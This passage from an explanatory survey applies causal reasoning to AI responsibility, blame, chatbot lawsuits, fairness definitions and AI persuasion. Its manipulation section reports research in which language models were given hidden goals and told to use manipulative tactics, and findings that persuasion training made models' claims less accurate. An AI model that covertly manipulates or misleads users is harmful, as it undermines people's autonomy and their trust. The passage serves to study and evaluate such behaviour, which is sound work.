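where k is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, because any of the six could have changed the result alone, so each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. With 1,001 votes to 0, the degree would be 1/501. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0.

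These degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 one, so a court could not use them to divide damages without rescaling them. They work better as a measure of how close an outcome came to depending on one action. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them this way to check fault tolerance in computer systems, where a component with degree 1 can bring about a failure alone.

The measure fits people's judgements fairly well. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it on a group game in which players counted triangles. It predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on the size of each player's error.

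Degrees of responsibility also depend on the model. Suzy's throw has degree 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, because Billy's throw must change before hers matters. In the model that records whose rock hit, her throw has degree 1, because Billy's rock actually missed and holding that miss fixed requires no change. If the evaluator rules out scenarios in which an accurate throw misses, the degree is 1/2 again.

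#### Several agents acting over time

AI systems often act alongside people or other systems, and each reacts to what the others have done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies responsibility in such settings. It models a team of agents who act over a series of steps, where each agent sees only part of the situation and chance affects what happens next.

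They show that the usual definitions go wrong when agents react to each other. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this, puts poison in the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

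Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require that a cause, together with any changes to other actions needed to show its effect, contain nothing unnecessary. If the assassin had put the poison in the water instead, the victim would have survived even if the bodyguard had acted the same way, so only the assassin's action is a cause. They also count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the alternative scenario.

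Chockler and Halpern's formula also creates a perverse incentive, because it can assign less responsibility to a more determined agent. If an assassin poisons a glass of water, and would have poisoned it at the next opportunity had he not done so, the formula gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because saving the victim would require changing both decisions. An assassin with no second attempt in mind would get 1. The formula would likewise reduce the responsibility of an AI system that was disposed to retry a harmful action if something stopped it the first time. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting changes to the agent's own later decisions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. Their method also averages over all the causes in which an agent took part, using weights that the evaluator chooses.

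They tested the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two, looking at games that one team failed to win. Even in a simple game, that failure can have many causes. In one five-round draw, they found 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have given the team a win, and most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the method took more of this information into account. In half of the games where the team took 12 actions, Halpern's definition wrongly treated at least two of those actions as parts of causes. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the method, and typically by less.

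#### When the evaluator must infer the noise

The 2022 experiments assumed that the evaluator knew all the noise, including every random influence on the opponents' choices. In practice an evaluator has only a record of what happened. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) infer from the record which noise values could have produced it. They draw many samples from those values, calculate each agent's responsibility under each sample, and average the results. An exhaustive search for causes soon becomes too slow, so they also developed a faster search method, which almost always did better than the alternatives in tests on three card games.

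When the record left too much uncertainty about the noise, it was sometimes impossible to approximate the true degrees of responsibility well, even with unlimited computing power.

Real cases would be harder still, because the method also assumes a coupling. It uses Gumbel-Max models, a family of structural causal models that exclude certain counterintuitive counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that other models can fit the same probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes. So an evaluator who reports an AI agent's degree of responsibility should say which model produced the figure and how much it varies across plausible values of the noise.

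### Blameworthiness

Degree of blame depends on what the agent believed, whereas causation and degree of responsibility do not. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility each could expect to bear before firing.

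This measure averages degrees of responsibility over the situations that the agent thought possible, so it still needs counterfactuals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a definition that mostly avoids them. They compare how probable the outcome was under the action taken, a, with how probable it was under an alternative, a′. The blameworthiness of a for the outcome, relative to a′, is

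max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

The probabilities are those the agent assigned before acting. The function c gives the cost of each action, and N sets how much costs matter. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across the available alternatives.

For example, suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would lower one person's probability of dying to 0.2 but would not save the other five. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Having to make a sacrifice excuses some failures to act. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference in Tom's probability of dying is 1, but few people would blame Bob, and a large enough sacrifice brings his blameworthiness close to 0.

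The difference in probabilities depends on two marginal distributions, so it belongs on the second rung. The cost term is less simple because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it with a nested counterfactual, in which the variables that represent costs are set to the values they would have had under the action. The term disappears when the actions cost the same, and it poses little difficulty when the costs are known in advance, such as the price of adding a safeguard.

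#### Blame without known causation

Treatment 2 from the section on harm raises survival from 50% to 80%, but 10% of all patients die with it and would have lived without it. Half of the patients who die after receiving it would therefore have survived untreated. Yet a doctor who prescribes it has a blameworthiness of 0 for any death, even one the treatment caused, because death is less likely with the treatment than without it. Calculating this blameworthiness requires only the two survival rates. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would be 10% in the simplest model of this case, but the survival rates alone would only narrow it to between 0 and 20%.

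Suppose a company releases a chatbot with a crisis risk of 3 in 1,000, although a version that cost the same would have had a risk of 2 in 1,000. If a particular user has a crisis, the probability that they would have avoided it with the other version (PN) is between 33% and 100%, so it is uncertain whether the choice of version caused the crisis. If the company knew the risks, its blameworthiness for that crisis is exactly 0.001, the difference between the two risks.

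That number looks far too small for a product with many users, and it depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Suppose there are a million users and their crises are independent. At least one user is practically certain to have a crisis with either version, so the company's blameworthiness for that outcome is about 0. Its blameworthiness for the outcome "more than 2,500 users have a crisis" is about 1, because the expected number is 3,000 with one version and 2,000 with the other. An evaluator can avoid this arbitrariness by reporting the expected number of additional crises, which is 1,000.

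#### Whose beliefs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes use the probabilities an agent should have had instead of the agent's actual beliefs. They do this, for example, when a driver who has drunk several beers sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or when a lazy doctor has not read a drug's warnings. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to consider what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed then, or what the agent believes afterwards. For an AI developer, the relevant beliefs might include what reasonable testing would have revealed. What an AI system itself believed is a harder question, and a later section discusses it together with intention.

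In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a group can be much more blameworthy than any of its members. They consider fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. Each can justifiably believe that the others will overfish whatever he does, so each has little blameworthiness. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, its blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could have saved the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that degrees of responsibility could help to divide the group's blame among its members, but they leave the method to further research. Companies that each release a slightly risky AI system could likewise argue that the others would release theirs anyway.

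### Lawsuits over chatbots

Several people have sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they attribute to ChatGPT. Their claims are allegations, and the probabilities below are invented to show what evidence could establish.

Some suits raise a but-for question with more than one step. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. On a but-for account, they would need to show that she would not have reduced it without the schedule, and that she would have lived if she had kept taking it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would need to show that he would otherwise have sought care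 earlier, and that this would have prevented the embolism. Each step can be more likely than not even when the two together are not. If the first step has a 70% probability, and the second has a 70% probability given the first, the probability of both is 49%.

The first step is about what one person would have decided without ChatGPT's advice. The transcript and the person's earlier behaviour are evidence about this, but usage statistics can't settle it. Medical studies may help with the second step, because they measure the effects of stopping a drug or delaying treatment.

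An existing illness complicates matters further. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards led ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness might have caused a crisis anyway. Suppose researchers compare a million chatbot users with a million otherwise similar people who don't use it, and find these numbers of crises:

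| | Crises with chatbot | Crises without chatbot | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an existing illness | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10% to 100% |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 200 | 80% to 100% |
| All | 3,000 | 2,000 | 33% to 100% |

The overall figures are not enough to decide whether the chatbot harmed a particular person. If they were divided by medical history, they would support a claim by someone with no existing illness, but would not decide a claim by someone who was already ill. The chatbot may still have harmed that person, so the courts would have to rely on evidence about the individual.

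When a claim concerns a chatbot's design, the natural comparison is with a safer design rather than with no chatbot. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. If the risk is 3 in 1,000 with the actual design, 2 in 1,000 without a chatbot and 1 in 1,000 with a safer design, PN is at least 33% compared with no chatbot but at least 67% compared with the safer design. A claimant could therefore meet the civil standard for the design but not for the product as a whole.

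The company could not estimate these risks from ordinary usage logs, because people who are already unwell may use a chatbot more, or use it differently. It could estimate the effect of a design change by giving each version to a random group of users, though it would need very large groups to measure outcomes as rare as suicide. It would also need to learn what happened to people after they stopped using the chatbot.

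OpenAI's defence in another case concerns blame at least as much as causation. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The argument about knowledge would matter even if the court were certain that the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, it concerns the probabilities that the company had or should have had. The existence of a duty to warn is a legal question that a definition of causation cannot answer.

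In negligence claims, the company's knowledge also matters. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation, announced three suits that accuse OpenAI of negligence resulting in the death of a 15-year-old and in mental health harms. An evaluator of such claims could examine what the company's tests of the released design and of safer alternatives showed before release, or what reasonable tests would have shown. These tests compare average results, so they could reveal a needless risk even if nobody can identify the users it harmed.

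## Fairness

Fairness also involves tracing an outcome to a cause. In most definitions, the outcome is a decision about a person, and the cause is a protected attribute of that person, such as race or sex, rather than an action. Some definitions compare how often a system decides in favour of each group. Others depend on whether the same person would have received a different decision as a member of another group.

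Suppose an employer uses an AI system to accept or reject job applicants. Let A be an applicant's group (0 or 1) and D the decision (1 for acceptance). Let M be a variable that group can affect and that can affect the decision, such as whether the applicant has a degree (1 for yes). D(a) is the decision the applicant would receive if their group were set to a, and M(a) is the value M would then have. D(a, m) is the decision they would receive if their group were set to a and M to m. Principal fairness also uses Y(d), the outcome the applicant would have after decision d.

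| Definition | What fairness requires | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given A = 0) = P(D = 1 given A = 1) | First |
| Counterfactual parity | P(D(0) = 1) = P(D(1) = 1) | Second |
| No controlled direct effect | P(D(0, m) = 1) = P(D(1, m) = 1) | Second |
| No natural direct effect | P(D(0, M(0)) = 1) = P(D(1, M(0)) = 1) | Third |
| No path-specific effect | Changing A along the unfair paths alone leaves P(D = 1) the same | Third |
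| Principal fairness | P(D = 1 given Y(0), Y(1), A) = P(D = 1 given Y(0), Y(1)) | Third |
| Counterfactual fairness | D(0) = D(1) for every individual | Third |

### Gaps between groups

Here are some invented hiring records:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate with a degree | 50% | 45% |
| Acceptance rate without a degree | 20% | 15% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 44% | 27% |

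The overall rates are 80% × 50% + 20% × 20% = 44% for group 0 and 40% × 45% + 60% × 15% = 27% for group 1. The gap is −17 percentage points, so the system violates demographic parity. An evaluator can see this from the records alone.

Counterfactual parity compares the rate if everyone belonged to group 0 with the rate if everyone belonged to group 1. If nothing else links group to the decision, these rates are also 44% and 27%. But the records can be misleading if people in the two groups have different reasons for applying.

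Neither condition depends on why a gap exists. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is subject here to Simpson's paradox, in which a gap in the overall figures can vanish or reverse within each department.

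The controlled direct effect removes one source of the gap by holding M fixed. In the hiring example it is −5 points, both when everyone has a degree and when nobody does. An evaluator could estimate an effect of this kind for a language model that screens CVs by changing only the name on each CV. But passing that test would not establish counterfactual parity, because the model could still reject more of group 1 for lacking degrees.

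*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) points out that a system could satisfy counterfactual parity while discriminating strongly against half of the population and strongly in favour of the other half. The paper calls the objection that no such balancing occurs in practice "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

### Natural direct effects

How much of the 17-point gap comes from the system's response to group itself, and how much from the difference in degrees? The natural direct effect gives one answer. It imagines treating everyone as a member of group 1 while letting each person keep the degree status they would have had in group 0:

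NDE = P(D(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(D(0, M(0)) = 1).

D(1, M(0)) is a nested counterfactual, like Y(1, M(0)) in the earlier example about sleep. Under certain assumptions, the "mediation formula" gives its probability by combining group 1's acceptance rates with group 0's degrees:

P(D(1, M(0)) = 1) = 45% × 80% + 15% × 20% = 39%.

The direct effect is therefore 39% − 44% = −5 points. The natural indirect effect, which runs through degrees, is 27% − 39% = −12 points. The two effects add up to the total gap.

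Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, sets out the assumptions behind the formula. Applied to hiring, they are:

1. No unrecorded factor influences both group and degree, or both group and decision.
2. Within each group, no unrecorded factor influences both degree and decision.
3. The recorded decisions are the ones that people's actual group and degree status would produce, and both groups include people with and without degrees.
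4. Whether someone would have a degree in group 0 is statistically independent of whether the system would accept them in group 1 with a given degree status.

The fourth assumption is called cross-world independence. An experimenter who could assign group and degree at random would secure the first two assumptions but not this one. It fails if group affects something else that influences both degrees and decisions, such as the quality of an applicant's school. An evaluator can look for such factors, but no data could refute the assumption itself.

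#### Two models of the same data

The two models below match on all the hiring data but imply different amounts of direct discrimination. In one, cross-world independence holds and the direct effect is −5 points.

In the other, 80% of people have high ability, and exactly these people would get a degree in group 0. In group 1, degrees depend on luck. The system ignores ability in group 0, but among group 1 applicants with degrees it accepts 51.25% of those with high ability and 20% of the rest, which averages to 45%. If we treated everyone as a member of group 1 but kept their degrees as they would be in group 0, all the degree holders would have high ability. The system would then accept 80% × 51.25% + 20% × 15% = 44%, so the natural direct effect is zero.

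Ability does not confound degrees and decisions within either group, because in group 0 it affects only degrees and in group 1 it affects only decisions. Even randomly assigning group and degree would not distinguish the two models, and the controlled direct effect is −5 points in both.

If we don't assume cross-world independence, the data are consistent with any natural direct effect from −19 to +16 points. If everyone belonged to group 1, the system would accept 45% of people if they all had degrees and 15% if none did. The effect is highest if everyone in the 45% would have a degree if they belonged to group 0, and everyone in the 15% would lack one. The system would then accept 60%, 16 points above 44%. The effect is lowest if as few people as possible would have, in group 0, the degree status that would get them accepted in group 1. The system would then accept 25%, 19 points below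 44%.

### Fair and unfair paths

Whether the 12-point indirect effect is unfair depends on whether the job requires a degree and perhaps on why fewer people in group 1 have one. An evaluator can use a path-specific effect to count only the causal routes from group to decision that they consider unfair.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a general formula for a set of unfair paths π and people with known characteristics o:

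P(D = 1 with A = 1 along π and A = 0 elsewhere | o) − P(D(0) = 1 | o).

If π contains only the direct path and o is empty, the effect is the natural direct effect. If π contains every path and o is a person's full record, requiring the effect to be zero gives counterfactual fairness.

Some path-specific effects are not identifiable even without hidden common causes. Suppose that someone's group affects which neighbourhood they live in, and the neighbourhood affects both their schooling and the system's decision. If only the route through schooling is unfair, the formula for the unfair effect requires the same person to live in two neighbourhoods at once, one for each route.

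Wu and colleagues calculate the tightest bounds on such effects when the causal diagram is known. Like Tian and Pearl, they use linear programming, but they apply it to the ways every variable in the diagram could respond to its causes.

A system counts as fair if the effect is within 10 points of zero. In simulated data with a hidden common cause, the bounds on the effect were 100 points wide. For one group they ran from −45 to +55 points, although the true effect was +15. In another simulation, with independent noise, the bounds on a path-specific effect were 17.7 and 18.4 points, which was enough to establish discrimination. An earlier method gave bounds of −26 and +27 points for the same data.

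They also studied counterfactual effects in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. The bounds showed unfairness for four groups and fairness for one, but were inconclusive for the other three.

### Second-rung replacements

To avoid the cross-world assumption, researchers have proposed replacements for natural effects. A randomised interventional effect gives each person a degree status drawn at random from the other group's distribution, among people with the same recorded characteristics, rather than the status that person would have had in the other group. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that natural effects start from individuals, whereas interventional effects start from subpopulations.

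In the hiring example, the interventional direct and indirect effects are again −5 and −12 points, because the same formula gives them without the fourth assumption. The indirect effect is useful for policy. If a random 80% of group 1 had degrees instead of 40%, the system would accept 39% of the group instead of 27%.

Miles proves that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose half of applicants would have a degree if they belonged to group 0 but not if they belonged to group 1, and the system would reject them with or without it. The other half wouldn't have a degree in either group, but the system would accept them only if they had one. Group therefore doesn't affect anyone's decision through degrees. Yet if everyone belonged to group 1 and a random half received degrees, matching the rate in group 0, the system would accept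 a quarter of applicants instead of none. The interventional indirect effect of belonging to group 1 rather than group 0 is therefore −25 points.

Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who expect this to happen only in extremely unusual settings, because it requires that there be no overlap between the people whose degrees depend on their group and the people whose acceptance depends on a degree. He replies that even with some overlap, the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign. This may not matter to a designer who wants to reduce a disparity, since the effect correctly predicts what redistributing degrees at random would do. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to claim that the system disadvantaged people through their lack of a degree.

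The separable effects approach divides the attribute into components that act through different routes. In hiring, one component might be the group that the name on a CV suggests, and another might be the group membership that affected the applicant's education. An experimenter could take applications from group 0 and replace the names with ones typical of group 1. If the name carries the whole direct effect, the resulting acceptance rate is P(D(1, M(0)) = 1). That rate would be 39% in the first of the two models above and 44% in the second, so this experiment could distinguish the models. Wu and Wang place separable effects on the second rung but warn that they make sense only if the components are real and someone could change them separately.

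### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues require that changing a person's group, along with everything their group affects, would leave the decision the same:

P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a).

X stands for the other recorded facts about the person. If those facts and the person's group fully determine the decision, the condition means that D(0) = D(1) for each person.

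Hiding the protected attribute from a system is not enough to make it fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that knows only the colour of the car overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race to the prediction corrects this, because the insurer can then separate the effect of aggression on car choice from the effect of race.

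#### Fairness without identification

A system is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect (Kusner et al., Lemma 1). Changing someone's group wouldn't change those variables, so it wouldn't change the decision. Applying the lemma doesn't require estimating any counterfactuals.

An evaluator still has to know which variables the attribute does not affect. An experiment could rule out an average effect but not opposite effects on different people, so the evaluator has to rely partly on background knowledge, such as the order of events.

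The method can also discard most of the useful information. Kusner and colleagues apply it to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believe race and sex affect all of these scores, so the method can use none of the recorded variables.

Their alternatives require stronger assumptions about the causal model. In one, they infer each student's underlying "knowledge", and in another, they use the part of each score that race and sex don't predict.

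| Predictor | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All data, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Scores only | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of each score | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy is small, but the last two predictors are fair only if their causal models are right. When several models are plausible, Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them.

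Lemma 1 also allows a system to use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, because the mother's race affects the child's and not the other way round. Kusner and colleagues answer that the mother's race should then count as a protected attribute too, but the definition of counterfactual fairness does not specify which attributes to protect.

#### An applicant with a disability

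In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) answers a criticism from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. It would be exceptional for this person to get the same grades as other applicants, yet they argue that a counterfactually fair system could treat the person as an average applicant without the disability.

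Silva's reply compares two applicants with the same score, say 70, only one of whom has the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the disabled applicant would have scored at least 70 without it, and the other would have scored at most 70 with it. A system can be counterfactually fair by basing its prediction on both of a person's potential scores, with and without the disability. If the prediction rises with each score, the system ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

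Silva accepts that such an applicant may still be less likely to succeed after admission. He suggests that institutions could share the losses from failure instead of rejecting people to protect them from it.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two conditions are nearly equivalent. If so, evaluators could replace counterfactual fairness, which requires counterfactual knowledge, with demographic parity, which they can check from records.

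"Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity" proves that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity "can be trivially modified" to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The proof treats the predictor's output as a hidden trait of the applicant and defines a new predictor that reports this trait. In the causal model constructed for the proof, the applicant's group does not affect this trait, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

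Silva objects that calling a number a hidden trait doesn't mean it would stay the same if the person's group were different. His counterexample is a system that rates each applicant by how many standard deviations their test score is from their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the ratings have the same distribution in each, so the system satisfies demographic parity.

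Whether the system is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores that the same person would get in each group. For example, if an applicant from group 0 scores one standard deviation above average and the correlation is 1, they would also score one standard deviation above average in group 1 and get the same rating. If the correlation is 0.5, their expected score in group 1 would be only half a standard deviation above average, and their rating would almost certainly change. No experiment can measure this correlation, so two models can make the same predictions for all the data but imply different answers about whether the system is fair.

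Rosenblatt and Witter use almost the same calculation as one of their benchmark algorithms. They recommend it partly because it preserves the order of applicants within each group. They also report that it beats three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Silva replies that they implemented one of those algorithms incorrectly, by letting it use every variable except the protected attributes.

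The mathematical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their theorem lets them choose a model to suit the predictor. An evaluator cannot do this, because fairness to real applicants depends on how their group actually affects their scores. Silva therefore seems to be right about what matters in practice.

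Rosenblatt and Witter also prove the converse, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. This holds if the system's inputs are statistically independent of group, but Silva notes that it can fail in other causal models. For example, a system that uses the mother's race can be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race and still accept the groups at very different rates. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves the implication for a model of admissions without confounding. Under that assumption, a gap in acceptance rates between groups refutes counterfactual fairness, but the absence of a gap does not establish it.

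### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some critics doubt that "had this person belonged to another race" has a clear meaning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that to understand counterfactual fairness, one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the actual one. For example, one would have to decide whether the person would have the same parents, neighbourhood and school.

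Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race can be shorthand for many specific changes, which may each be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, experimenters can change the race that employers perceive by changing the names on job applications. Silva adds that the complexity of race is no reason to deny that some aspects of it can be causes. This reply works best when the evaluator specifies which aspect is at issue.

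The objection also affects second-rung definitions, since counterfactual parity involves setting everyone's group to one value. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the problem extends beyond social categories. Testing a claim about an intervention requires first saying which real actions count as that intervention. If an action counts only when its results match the model's predictions, no experiment could refute the model.

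Several approaches avoid intervening on the attribute. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes counterfactual criteria that do this for individuals and groups. Miles describes a version of the interventional indirect effect that changes only the intermediate variable. In the hiring example, this effect measures how many more members of group 1 the system would accept if they had degrees as often as group 0 does, which makes sense even if nobody can change a person's race.

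### Principal fairness

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) also avoids the objection, because its definition concerns the effects of the decision, not of the protected attribute. The definition requires a system to make the same decisions, on average, about people whom the decision would affect in the same way, whatever their group. For example, a hospital should be equally likely to treat patients from either group who would survive only if treated.

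*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that even unlimited data generally cannot establish whether a system satisfies this condition, because the condition depends on the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). Suppose half of each group has a certain marker, and a hospital treats only those patients. In both groups, the survival rate is 50% with treatment and 50% without it, both for patients who have the marker and for those who don't. The treatment may affect nobody's survival, in which case the hospital is fair.

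But the treatment may instead save half of the patients with the marker in group 1 and kill the other half, and do the same to patients without the marker in group 0. The hospital would then treat everyone the treatment would save in group 1 and no one it would save in group 0. No trial could distinguish this case from one in which the treatment does nothing.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies principal fairness to judges who decide whether to release people before trial. It compares decisions with and without an algorithm's risk assessment. It measures unfairness as the largest difference between groups in the judges' decisions, among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. The algorithm improves fairness if it makes that difference smaller. Randomising which cases come with a risk assessment shows its average effect on decisions,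 but sorting defendants by how detention would affect them still requires assumptions about the joint distribution.

Wu and Wang describe "principal counterfactual parity", a 2025 proposal by Li and colleagues that combines this approach with changes to the protected attribute. In university admissions, it considers only applicants whose grades would be the same whichever group they belonged to, and requires that changing their group would not change their admission rate. This avoids blaming the university for differences that arise through grades. But to find these applicants, an evaluator would need to know how each person's grades depend on their group, so the proposal faces both the coupling problem and the objection to treating race or sex as a cause.

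## Manipulation

An AI system can also affect people by changing what they believe, want or do. One chatbot might talk a patient into taking their medicine, while another talks the same patient into a loan they can't afford. A trial could find the two equally persuasive. To decide whether either manipulates people, an evaluator also has to know how the influence works and how it affects the person.

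*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four parts that a definition of manipulation might include. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be explained as planning to reach some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how it is trying to change them. The fourth part is harm to the people it influences.

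| Part | What the evaluator asks | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing the person's state, and nothing else, change the system's reward? | Third |
| Intent | Would the system act differently if it didn't need the influence to reach its objective? | Second for its general behaviour, third for a single episode |
| Covertness | Does the person know how the system is trying to change them? | First |
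| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would have been? | Second for an average, third for individuals |

A definition of manipulation that requires several parts belongs on the highest rung that any of them needs. If one part is harm to the individual, an evaluator needs counterfactual knowledge to prove manipulation, even after reading the system's plans and interviewing the user. Disproving manipulation can be easier, because the evaluator only has to show that one part is missing. If the definition requires covertness, for example, it is enough to show that the user understood what the system was doing.

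Leaving harm out of the definition would make manipulation easier to prove, but the definition would cover too much. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. They don't settle on a single definition, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intent.

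### What persuasion trials measure

Most experiments on AI persuasion estimate an average change in belief or behaviour, which is a second-rung quantity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with a total sample of 76,977. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting models to use more information, but where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

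*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The comparison is between two average effects, so it is also on the second rung.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions. In its studies, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which either argued for a real petition or discussed a neutral topic. They were then asked to sign the petition with their names and email addresses. Arguing for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also led people to give more money to the organisation behind the petition.

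The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Because this correlation compares versions, it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds also signed. An exploratory analysis suggests that the two groups were often different people, since attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did.

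*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examines manipulation more directly. It reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read information cards.

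The model changed beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed between subjects and countries. But the cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much more a conversation influences people than slanted reading material does. It doesn't show what people would have believed if nobody had tried to influence them.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their opinions before and after the conversation. These measurements don't necessarily show the effect on each person, because someone's answer can change for other reasons, such as thinking about the subject for longer. The opinion each person would have reached without the conversation remains unknown.

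### The persuasion rate

Suppose 40% of people agree with a proposal without hearing a message about it, and 55% agree after hearing it. The average effect is 15 percentage points. An evaluator might instead ask what share of the people who would otherwise disagree are won over by the message. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define this share, the persuasion rate, as

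P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0),

where Y = 1 means agreement. It leaves out people who would agree anyway, but it requires the joint distribution, so Wu and Wang place it on the third rung.

An average effect of 15 percentage points means that the message persuades at least 15% of people. They are among the 60% who would disagree without it, so the persuasion rate is at least 15/60 = 25%. The rate is highest, at 55/60 or about 92%, if everyone who agrees after the message would otherwise have disagreed. In that case, the message also turns all of the proposal's original supporters against it.

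| Response to the message | Fewest put off | Intermediate case | Most put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees only with the message | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| Agrees only without it | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Agrees either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
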